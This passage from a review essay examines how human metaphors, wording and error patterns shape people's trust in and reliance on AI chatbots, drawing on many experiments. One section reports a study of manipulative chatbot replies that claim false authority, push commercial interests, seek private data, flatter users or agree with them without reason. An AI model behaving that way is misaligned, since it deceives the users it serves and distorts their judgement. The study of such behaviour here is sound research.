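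Technical terms can mislead users as easily as human metaphors can. "Machine learning" may wrongly suggest that a chatbot learns from every correction. Lin also cites research in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one.

People can only build theories from the errors they notice. Two thirds of the chatbot users in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% said they had recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. These clues help users spot inconsistent or absurd answers, but not a wrong birthday in a well-written reply. A user who has only caught absurd errors may conclude that AI errors usually look absurd and that a sensible reply can be trusted.

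A few participants lost trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination. One said they now felt insecure about every answer AI had given them, and another wondered whether to give up ChatGPT. Learning about hallucinations led these people to doubt all of AI's answers, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information from a language model, but trusted the technology more once they saw advantages in using it. Those advantages may have little to do with accuracy. A chatbot can save someone an hour of typing and still get dates wrong, so the time saved is not evidence that its dates are correct.

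Other failures involve manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 people read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative chatbot reply and a neutral one. Participants readily objected when a chatbot claimed false authority, pushed a commercial interest, asked for private information or agreed with the user for no good reason. They were more likely to miss flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or to accept them as normal chatbot behaviour. Manipulation is probably harder to notice in ordinary use, because users have no neutral reply to compare it with.

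Users who see a chatbot as a people-pleaser may still like its replies. Most participants who noticed the manipulation resisted replies they considered deceptive, but some accepted or even preferred them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining.

Participants also disagreed about who was responsible. They named the company and its developers, the model, or the user, and often said responsibility was shared or unclear. Someone who blames the company may switch products, while someone who blames their own wording may rephrase the question and accept whatever answer comes next. The study shows that these views exist, but with 34 participants it is too small to measure how common they are.

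### Human and statistical explanations side by side

Many people see AI as both a person and a machine. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants described a robot that "tries to think" because it processes information, but has no feelings. Another said AI was like Google pretending to be human. A student in the school study compared AI to a brain because it collects data and makes the data meaningful. Classifying such answers as either human or mechanical loses part of their meaning.

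Lin stresses that researchers and policymakers, like ordinary users, can hold both informal and technical explanations, and that "folk" describes a kind of explanation rather than a lack of education. Kempton similarly suspected that most Americans combined the two theories of the thermostat, though he had no formal data.

A user, or even an engineer, could sincerely say both "It predicts likely text" and "It misunderstood me" without contradiction, because the explanations can answer different questions. The first explains why a chatbot makes errors at all, while the second suggests rephrasing the question.

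Switching between explanations is a problem when people do it to suit what they already want to do. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used language models. Many thought the models were harming their writing, thinking or skills, but kept using them. The paper describes a cycle in which a failure draws a student's attention to a risk, such as false information or losing a skill. The student tries to reduce the risk, for instance by checking answers or limiting the model to certain tasks, and then finds a justification for the risk that remains, until another failure starts the cycle again.

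Students switched between seeing the model as a tool and seeing it as something like a person, depending on the risk they faced, and Viana and colleagues argue that this helped them keep relying on it. According to earlier research they cite, people can forgive a social partner's misstep and so avoid asking whether the system is reliable. For example, a hypothetical student who finds a false reference might say, "It's only a tool, so I have to check it." When the next summary leaves out the main argument, the same student might say, "It was having a bad day," and forgive the error. It matters when the student uses each explanation, and a survey that asked for a choice between "tool" and "person" would not record that.

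The students' continued use of AI also doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted it. Viana and colleagues argue that refusing to use it would have put the students at a disadvantage against peers who used it.

### Which comes first, the metaphor or the trust?

Most of these studies are correlational, so they can't show that a metaphor causes trust. Someone may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or they may start calling it a friend because a year of useful answers has led them to trust it. A third factor, such as enthusiasm for technology, may also produce both. In Cheng and colleagues' data, how much people used AI was the best single predictor of trust, and heavy use could easily affect the metaphors people choose as well.

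Cheng and colleagues asked for the metaphor before asking about trust, and they acknowledge that this order may have influenced those answers. A participant who had just written that AI steals from artists might well report less trust than otherwise. Colombatto and colleagues varied the order of the advice and rating tasks and found no clear effect on the ratings of intelligence or experience. Taking the advice is therefore less likely to have changed the ratings, but people who already trusted ChatGPT could still have rated it as more intelligent and taken more of its advice.

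In the experiments on crime metaphors, participants generally said the statistics had influenced them most, even when their proposals varied with the metaphor they had read. Users who explain why they trust a chatbot may be equally mistaken about their reasons, so asking them doesn't settle whether metaphors affect their trust. Cheng and colleagues suggest following the same people over time to see whether their metaphors change before or after their trust does. Experiments that randomly assign different wording can test the effect of the words more directly.

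The interviews with graduate students suggest that people sometimes adopt the metaphor only after the model fails, to help them accept the failure. These students already depended on the model and expected to keep using it. When it failed, one way they coped was to think of it as a person who had made a mistake.

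## Do human terms for AI change belief and reliance?

To test whether a metaphor changes people's trust in AI or only reflects it, researchers can randomly assign people to groups, describe the same AI to each group in different words, and compare what the groups believe or do. Random assignment spreads people who would call AI a friend and people who would call it a thief across the groups, so a difference between groups comes from the words or from chance. Most of these experiments vary how they introduce the AI, and very few vary how they describe its mistakes.

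### A toddler or a trained professional

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 140 people plan a holiday with a travel chatbot. They first told four groups, in one sentence, that the bot was modelled after either a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and gave a fifth group no metaphor. In an earlier survey, people had rated the executive and the professional as more competent than the other two, and the toddler and the professional as warmer than the teenager and the executive.

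Five customer-service workers, rather than a bot, typed the replies using a fixed list of hotels and flights, and told participants when the list didn't contain an answer. The workers did not know which metaphor a participant had read, so the groups received the same quality of help.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
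| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Willingness to try it (80 other people, who never used it) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People who expected the bot to be like a toddler or a teenager liked it better after using it than people who expected an expert. But the last row shows that few people would have tried a bot described that way.

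Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how expectations affect judgement here. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected, so low expectations make judgements more favourable. According to assimilation theory, people adjust their judgement towards what they expected, so high expectations make it more favourable. The results for competence support contrast theory, while those for warmth give some support to assimilation theory, because people who expected a warm bot were more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85) and wrote more to it (101 words per conversation against 82).

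Usability ratings rose after the chat in both groups, by 1.61 points with the low-competence metaphors and 0.48 with the high-competence ones. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that users are less forgiving when a supposedly competent agent makes a mistake. A simpler explanation for their figures is that the bot did better, on average, than both groups expected, and exceeded the low-competence group's expectations by more. In a further experiment with 120 people and five metaphors of increasing competence, only the toddler metaphor stood out. Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler and between 3.35 and 3.55 for a young student, a recent graduate and a trained professional.

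These results seem to conflict with the survey by Cheng and colleagues, in which people whose metaphors for AI suggested competence tended to trust it more. But those people chose their own metaphors, perhaps because of how much they already trusted AI, while in the travel experiment the metaphor came first.

If a news report that a chatbot hallucinated lowers readers' expectations, the contrast may make the chatbot's next few correct answers impress them more than they should. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the bot never failed at its task and nobody measured whether participants accepted false information. Khadpe and colleagues recommend testing both a failed task and a less competent agent.

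All four metaphors were also human, so the experiment compares descriptions of an AI as different kinds of people. It provides little evidence about whether to describe an AI as a person at all.

### Product descriptions with and without a mind

In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) compared human and non-human wording in a study of 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK. Participants read short advertisements for eight pairs of invented products, such as personal assistants, drones and legal advisers. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, was advertised in human terms and the other without them. The human terms described the product as thinking, acting, communicating or having biological parts such as neurons. Participants then chose which product they would trust more for their own use, which they thought would give its users better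 output, or both.

Products whose advertisements used human terms won 51.0% of the choices about personal trust and 50.9% of those about output, where 50% would indicate no effect. With nearly 5,000 choices for each question, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points if the choices are treated as independent. An overall effect of more than two or three points is therefore unlikely.

The product itself mattered far more than the human wording. In the first round, 81% of participants said they would trust a shopping app called Shoppr over its rival WardrobEase, and the preference held whichever app was described in human terms. Many participants explained their choices by what would happen if the product failed. One was more willing to trust AI to transport goods than to transport people.

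An average near 50% could hide effects in opposite directions, and there are some signs of this. People chose the personal assistant described in human terms 56% of the time, and did so again in a second round, when Inie and colleagues used a different type of human wording. They chose the drone described in human terms only 43% of the time in the first round, but about half the time in the second. With so many comparisons, a few differences would arise by chance. The result for personal assistants is the most convincing because it recurred.

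The plain wording also misled some participants, who thought it described a different technology. One advertisement replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and a participant who disliked AI said they would trust that product with their data more than any AI. Another preferred a legal adviser because it didn't use neural networks, although the advertisement had only renamed them "weighted networks". A company might therefore gain unearned trust by no longer saying "AI".

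The name of a technology can affect opinions in other settings too. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) varied the term for a decision-making system. According to a summary by Tech Monitor, people saw "artificial intelligence" as more complex and human-like than a "computer program", but less controllable. The term also affected how fair and trustworthy they rated a system's decisions about workers, such as who should do which task. Participants in both studies judged systems they had only read about, and none had to decide whether to accept an answer.

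### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, came closer to ordinary use. They made three videos about language models, each under five minutes. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, the tool video suggested uses such as summarising text, and the companion video presented models as social partners that might genuinely connect with people. In the first experiment, 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

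The companion video raised these ratings to an average of 5.00 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 for emotional ones, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 in the other groups. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions that the video had not stated, as structure-mapping theory predicts. But the video did not persuade them that language models have bodily capacities.

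The companion group believed the models had richer minds but trusted their output less than the tool group did (4.31 versus 4.77). Trust among people who watched the machine video or no video fell in between.

A second experiment, nine months later, measured reliance. After watching one of the videos or none, 604 people who seldom or never used language models answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. With each question they saw a reply that the researchers had prepared and attributed to "Theta", an invented AI system. Half of the replies gave the wrong answer and, independently of that, half contradicted themselves. For example, one reply said that jellyfish went into space before cockroaches, then mentioned that cockroaches had been on earlier missions.

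The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the four groups agreed with Theta almost equally often:

| Video | Share of answers that agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

This does not rule out a small effect. Each group had about 150 people who gave eight answers each. Even if those answers were independent, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more.

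A small effect would also fit the rest of the data. People who credited language models with more cognitive capacity agreed with Theta more often, while emotional capacity made no clear difference. This matches what Colombatto and colleagues found with advice attributed to ChatGPT. But the link was weak. In the first experiment, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point, and a rise of that size was associated with only about 1.6 more agreements per 100 answers. Even if the belief caused the agreement, this experiment would probably have missed an effect that small.

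The machine video had one effect on reliance. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of self-contradictory replies, compared with 62% overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that describing language models as machines may make people more sceptical when a model is unreliable.

This scepticism probably did not help. Half of the self-contradictory replies were right, so rejecting them more often would avoid some errors and cause others. If the extra rejections were split evenly between right and wrong replies, accuracy would not change. The appendix breaks accuracy down by whether Theta was right and whether it contradicted itself, but not by video. It reports an accuracy of 45.1% for consistent replies and 44.9% for contradictory ones, although the main text says that consistency affected accuracy. The machine video may therefore have made viewers more suspicious but no better at spotting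 errors, like Ben in the earlier example.

In daily life, a chatbot that contradicts itself may well be wrong more often than one that doesn't. If so, the same scepticism would be useful, but the experiment could not show this because the researchers had deliberately removed the link between contradiction and error. The machine video would still help only with errors that leave a visible sign, and not with a false birthday in a consistent reply.

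Participants were generally poor at spotting Theta's errors. They agreed with about 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suspect that people already held mistaken beliefs about the topics. A wrong answer that matches what the user already believes is hard to catch whatever metaphor describes the AI. For example, one question asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, and many people have never heard that echidnas lay eggs.

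Using the system also weakened some of the beliefs the videos had encouraged. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave them 5.41, while those who rated them beforehand gave them 5.83. The tool group showed a similar drop.

### News articles in two versions

Critics of human terms for AI usually assume that these terms change what readers think. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) called this assumption "largely unexamined" in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* and tested it with longer texts. They took seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about language models or recommendation systems and edited each set into two versions. One version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody fully understands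 the mechanisms behind them. A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI.

Hou and colleagues asked participants the same questions before and after reading: who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. They excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which screened out people who skipped the text. Of the 815 who remained, 718 had read one of the edited sets.

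An ordinary significance test can't show that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with an effect and without one. Across both technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of human wording on 12 of 13 outcomes. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI would equal human teachers within 10 to 20 years.

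The evidence is weaker for language models alone, because only 337 people read about them. It favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. The question about teachers gave weak evidence of an effect, which is unsurprising with so many comparisons.

The articles about dangers did change opinions. Readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively, and their answers to that question were about 147,000 times as probable if reading had shifted their views as if it hadn't. They also became less confident in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after reading, which could account for part of the shift. The comparison of human and plain wording doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

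Hou and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop in which people who read human terms start using them. Participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot before and after reading. The human wording had no clear effect on their descriptions. People who read about dangers used more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor was only 2.7, and they call the evidence for another result, with a Bayes factor of 2.9, weak.

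Hou and colleagues did not measure reliance or the errors that readers expected, so the experiment could have changed readers' ideas about when to believe a chatbot without changing their views about jobs and society. Their closest measure used a scenario in which a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked how responsible the customer, the developer and the AI were. They were judging blame for an error they already knew about, whereas a user has to notice the error first.

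### When the words describe the act being judged

Wording has clearer effects when people judge the act that the words describe. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), participants read a short story in which "Dr. AI" gave dangerous health advice. One version presented the AI as the agent that gave the advice, and the other presented it as an instrument. The wording affected how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI and its makers.

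*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports a similar result for an AI success. Participants read an account of the making of an artwork that described the AI either as a human artist's tool or as an artist. Those who read about an AI artist saw the AI as more human-like and gave it more of the responsibility for the work.

Hou and colleagues found no such effect on responsibility, perhaps because their human wording appeared in general articles and the harmful events came later, in separate scenarios. In the Dr. AI story, the same sentence described the harm and presented the AI as either the one who caused it or a tool. If that explains the difference, a sentence like "the chatbot lied to a customer" could affect whom readers blame for that lie without changing what they think of chatbots in general.

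Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, showed 546 participants the same conversation with an AI. One group read on a label that the conversation contained fabricated information, and the other that someone had verified it as accurate. The first group trusted the AI less, felt less able to control its errors and was more frustrated.

This shows that a statement about an error can affect trust even when the AI's output stays the same. It doesn't show that the word "fabricated" had an effect of its own, because the labels also gave opposite information about accuracy. There was also no group without a label, so the verified label may have raised trust as much as the other label lowered it. Participants in the first group also scored lower for "dependence", but Liu and colleagues use that term for problems such as difficulty cutting down on AI, not for accepting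 wrong answers.

### Why the effects are small

The simplest explanation is that one short text isn't enough. People come across phrases like "the AI thinks" every week, and an effect too small to detect after one reading might build up over years. Hou and colleagues consider this possible, and nobody has ruled it out. But the text's brevity can't be the whole explanation, because one reading about dangers changed people's view of AI's effect on society, and a five-minute video changed their beliefs about AI's mind.

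Another possibility is that most of the human terms in these experiments were too familiar to affect readers. People have seen "neural network" and "the model decides" so often that they may no longer think of a brain or a person, as the career of metaphor suggests. The idea that a language model is a companion who might connect with you is newer to most people, and it did change beliefs. This is only suggestive, since the companion video also argued for the comparison at length. Familiarity would also explain why removing human terms made so little difference in the articles, which still referred to "learning" and "language models" in both versions.

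Strong prior opinions could also limit the effect of a few words. By November 2024, 86% of the people in Chen and colleagues' first experiment had used ChatGPT at least a few times, although the researchers had chosen people without expertise in AI. The travel bot was new to everyone who tried it, and a single sentence affected how they rated it. Prior opinions seem to limit the effect of a change in style more than a change in content, because people also have opinions about whether AI is good for society, and those shifted easily after a frightening article.

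Many of the outcomes were also far removed from actual use of AI. People choosing between two imaginary products, or predicting the future of teaching, consider many things besides the wording of a text. This explanation fits the experiments on advertisements and articles, but not Theta, where people had to accept or reject actual answers and the videos still made little difference.

In that experiment, the answers themselves had much more influence than the videos. People agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent replies and 62% of its contradictory ones, a gap of 23 percentage points, while the largest gap between any two videos was about two points. The wording of an answer can also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence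 in the system and agreed with it less often. That phrase is as human as anything in the companion video, but it concerns a specific answer, and users read it while deciding whether to agree.

Experiments that compare human wording with plain wording may also be too broad, because they combine terms that suggest very different people. Khadpe and colleagues found large differences in people's ratings when they compared one human metaphor with another. A liar, a guesser and a patient who hallucinates differ in what they know and want. If a study averaged the effects of these terms and compared the result with "malfunctioned", the effects could cancel out and the study could find no difference, even if each term changed what readers expected.

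### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have changed only the word for an AI failure, such as "hallucination", "fabrication" or "error", and then measured which later answers people accepted. The central claim, that these words lead users to rely on AI when they shouldn't, therefore lacks a direct test, as does the opposite claim that they are harmless figures of speech.

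Researchers have tested other ways of preparing people for errors. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments on general warnings, explanations, and descriptions of the situations in which an AI tends to fail. The experiments on descriptions are especially relevant because the researchers measured both how many errors people detected and whether they relied on the AI appropriately. A metaphor would have to prepare people for those situations with a single word.

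*AI Hallucinations* (2024) found little agreement on what the term means and collected alternatives including "delusion", "falsification", "mistakes" and "fact fabrication". The review favours "fact fabrication", arguing that it avoids the negative connotations of "hallucination". But "fact fabrication" may have negative connotations too, since a person who fabricates evidence usually means to deceive. An experiment could test whether readers assume the same of a chatbot.

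One group could read that a chatbot had hallucinated a date. Other groups could read that it had fabricated the date, guessed it or lied about it, and a control group that it had given the wrong date. All the reports would need to give the same facts, including how often the chatbot is wrong, or the groups would differ in what they knew. Participants would then accept or reject a series of right and wrong answers, as in the experiments proposed earlier.

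The experiment would probably need more than the thousand or so people that the crime studies suggested. If the word changed agreement by only two percentage points, from 75% to 77%, researchers would need about 7,000 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If each person gave eight answers, that would take about 900 people per group, or 4,500 for the five groups, and more if each person's answers were correlated.

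Trust would need a separate measure. The first experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* included misleading AI-generated articles. It measured participants' general trust in AI separately from their reliance on specific false information, which it tested with questions that required inferences. A study of failure words that used both measures could find readers who say that a lying chatbot can't be trusted and then use the next false date it gives.

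## What do people infer from one AI mistake about the next?

People can judge an AI as if it were a person even when nobody describes it in human terms. Someone who watches a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" may decide not to let it check a contract, because a person who couldn't count letters would be bad at checking contracts. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection, the assumption that whatever makes a task easy or hard for humans also makes it easy or hard for AI.

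### Why an easy mistake counts for more

Dreyfuss and Raux begin with the way people judge each other, which they call the ability model. An observer assumes that each person has one level of ability in a subject such as maths. The chance of success, *p*, rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Now compare a more able person with a less able one. The model also assumes that two ratios rise as tasks get harder:

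*p*(more able) ÷ *p*(less able)  and  [1 − *p*(more able)] ÷ [1 − *p*(less able)]

The first ratio makes success on a hard task strong evidence of high ability, because less able people seldom manage it. The second makes failure on an easy task strong evidence of low ability, because able people seldom fail one. Common methods for scoring school tests share both properties. (Dreyfuss and Raux print the second condition the other way round, but their prediction needs this version.)

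Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to have high or low ability. High-ability agents pass 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while low-ability agents pass 70% and 10%. Before seeing any results, the user expects the AI to pass 35% of hard tasks, halfway between 60% and 10%. Then it fails an easy task. The chance that it has high ability falls to

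0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.30) ≈ 6%

and the user now expects it to pass only 13% of hard tasks. If it had failed a hard task instead, the user would still expect 25%.

These conclusions are sound if the AI resembles the people in the model. Suppose instead that the AI's chance of passing a task does not depend on how hard the task is for humans, and that the AI is either a good system that passes 60% of all tasks or a poor one that passes 10%. The last column of the table gives the correct expectation in that case.

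| What the user sees | Chance of high ability, for a user who projects | Expected success on hard tasks, for a user who projects | Correct expectation if human difficulty is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| The AI fails an easy task | 6% | 13% | 25% |
| The AI fails a hard task | 31% | 25% | 25% |
| The AI passes an easy task | 58% | 39% | 53% |
| The AI passes a hard task | 86% | 53% | 53% |

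After seeing an AI fail one easy task, a user who judges it as they would a person expects it to do about half as well on hard tasks as it probably will. The user also gives the AI too little credit after it succeeds at an easy task.

Projection can also be partial. Dreyfuss and Raux write

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). They show that a perfectly rational user would follow this formula if they started from human difficulty and had only a vague impression of what is hard for the AI. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ becomes. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore decline to call projection a bias. A user could avoid it by judging each kind of task separately, but would need many more examples to learn anything.

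### Predictions about people and ChatGPT

To test their model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which AI success was unrelated to human difficulty. They gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice questions from an international maths test for schools, and measured difficulty by the share of adults who got each question wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and failed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard. They used GPT-3.5 in August 2023, which is now very old, and don't present the result as typical of AI in general.

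They then asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on such questions, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a question's difficulty for humans, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

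The smaller drop for ChatGPT could mean that people project only partly, or that they project fully but think computers are good at maths. The second explanation has some support, because the tenth of participants most optimistic about human performance predicted nearly the same drop for people (3.5 points) as others did for ChatGPT.

In the next stage, participants predicted ChatGPT's success on a hard question, saw its answer to a different one, and revised their prediction. As the ability model implies, their confidence rose more when ChatGPT had succeeded on a hard question than on an easy one, and fell more when it had failed an easy question than a hard one. The estimated difference was about 13 percentage points for successes but only about 5 for failures. People therefore seem more easily impressed by hard successes than put off by easy mistakes.

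Participants' predictions were also much more accurate for people than for ChatGPT. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants likewise predicted other people's choices much better than an AI's.

### Sixty choices between a person and an AI

Projection can also lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. A manager who sees an AI do better than the staff on hard tasks, and who thinks in terms of a single ability, will conclude that it must be better at easy tasks too. Another manager, who has a low opinion of the AI and never tries it, won't see any evidence against that opinion. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully will not settle on using AI for only the easy tasks or only the hard ones, even where that would work best. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a similar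 habit among users, who tend to decide that a language model either can or can't do something.

In an experiment on such choices, Dreyfuss and Raux made two pools of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy pool and 23% of the hard pool, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants chose between a person and the AI for each of 60 problems, and after each choice saw whether their pick had solved it. They then decided who would solve ten more problems from each pool. It was best to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

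Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with a "black box", which had none of these features. The instructions described Morgan's actions in the active voice and the black box's in the passive voice.

| Final decision | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) | Expected right answers out of 20 |
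|---|---|---|---|
| AI for both pools (over-adoption) | 34% | 15% | 13.2 |
| AI for hard problems only (the best plan) | 55% | 73% | 14.4 |

Even after 60 rounds of feedback, a third of the participants who worked with Morgan still used it for problems that people solved more often than it did. This lowered their scores only slightly, by about one right answer in 20. They would have done much worse by using people for every problem, with an expected score of 10.1.

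The experiment can't show which human feature mattered, because the name, the logo, the typing and the grammar all changed together. The name "black box" may also have made participants wary, since they expected less of the black box from the start and chose it less often during the 60 rounds. The difference in over-adoption remained when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for people's initial expectations, so general wariness probably doesn't explain all of it. By the end, people who thought Morgan was good at one pool also tended to think it was good at the other. There was no such link for the black box, as one would expect if its presentation reduced projection.

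The evidence that the black box improves decisions is weaker than the evidence that it reduces over-adoption. In Dreyfuss and Raux's first sample, of 309 people, it also reduced over-adoption but didn't increase the share who chose the best plan. They concluded that many participants had misjudged which pool was harder for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. That explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the data, and the evidence for better decisions comes only from the 117 people in the second sample.

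The previous section's experiments on human and non-human wording mostly found small effects on reliance, but this experiment found a larger effect. One difference is that its participants had to learn from feedback. A name or logo may affect what people conclude when an AI fails more than how much they trust it at first.

### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

Besides projecting human standards of difficulty onto AI, people can judge its errors by how understandable they would be in a person. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, the parenting website of the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares a parent's question with a stock of prepared questions and shows the prewritten answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about something else.

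In one pair of real conversations, parents asked which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food. Both answers are useless to someone choosing a car seat, but a person might make the first mistake and would be very unlikely to make the second. Raux explained in an interview with Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that two wordings that look equivalent to people may not be equivalent for an AI.

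The researchers collected five such pairs. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other. Then 905 current or expectant parents each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones, either both reasonable or both unreasonable. Participants' estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more, after the unreasonable failures than after the reasonable ones. When the researchers offered a link to either Dewey or a list of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used Dewey, which is only about 6 and 15 people.

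Dewey answers most questions well, so Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra loss of trust as misplaced. But the experiment didn't test whether a strange error from Dewey makes another error more likely. It does show that people take the strangeness of an error into account even when the answer is no less useful.

This habit is worrying for anyone who wants users to catch errors. A parent can see at once that advice about baby food doesn't answer a question about car seats. A wrong answer on the right subject is easier to accept by mistake, yet it damages trust less. The false birthday from earlier is this kind of error, since it has the form of a correct answer and a person could easily have misremembered the date.

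### How far one mistake spreads

The maths and parenting experiments each stayed within one field. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined what people infer about a model's ability in one field from its answers in another. It defines the human generalization function as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered a different one. Its 18,972 examples use questions from 79 sets on subjects such as law, arithmetic and moral philosophy. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate.

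For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people who saw how a model answered one didn't revise their prediction about the other. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom doesn't change what people expect of its arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the ability model can explain this, because people think of maths and physics as related abilities but of maths and literature as separate ones.

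When people revised their estimates, they did so in a consistent way. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a fairly small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the previous answer was correct. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

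Errors on very basic questions may affect people's expectations about the widest range of other tasks. In one example, BERT predicted that people would learn little about a model's ability in advanced chemistry from seeing it get a simple question about colour right, but would probably change their minds about that ability if it got the question wrong. The ability model implies the same pattern, though Vafa and colleagues warn against treating such examples as universal rules.

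People's generalisations can make a better model more dangerous to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a problem in multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics. If the user then asks it ten questions in each of the three areas, it gets 20 right and ten wrong. A user who asks the first model ten questions, all in arithmetic, gets ten right answers and no wrong ones.

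To measure this problem in real models, Vafa and colleagues gave each prediction the score

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the importance of spotting wrong answers. The user should rely on the model only when *b* is at least 50% if α is 1, or at least 99% if α is 99. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate people's beliefs and compared eight models. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. They conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences.

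The evidence for that ranking is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores, from a sample of 500 pairs, lay between 0.379 and 0.392. A safer conclusion is that people were hardly better at anticipating the errors of the most capable model than of the least capable. The models also date from 2023, and the survey showed people one answer at a time, whereas regular users see hundreds.

### An experiment with no clear penalty for easy mistakes

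In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no clear difference. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

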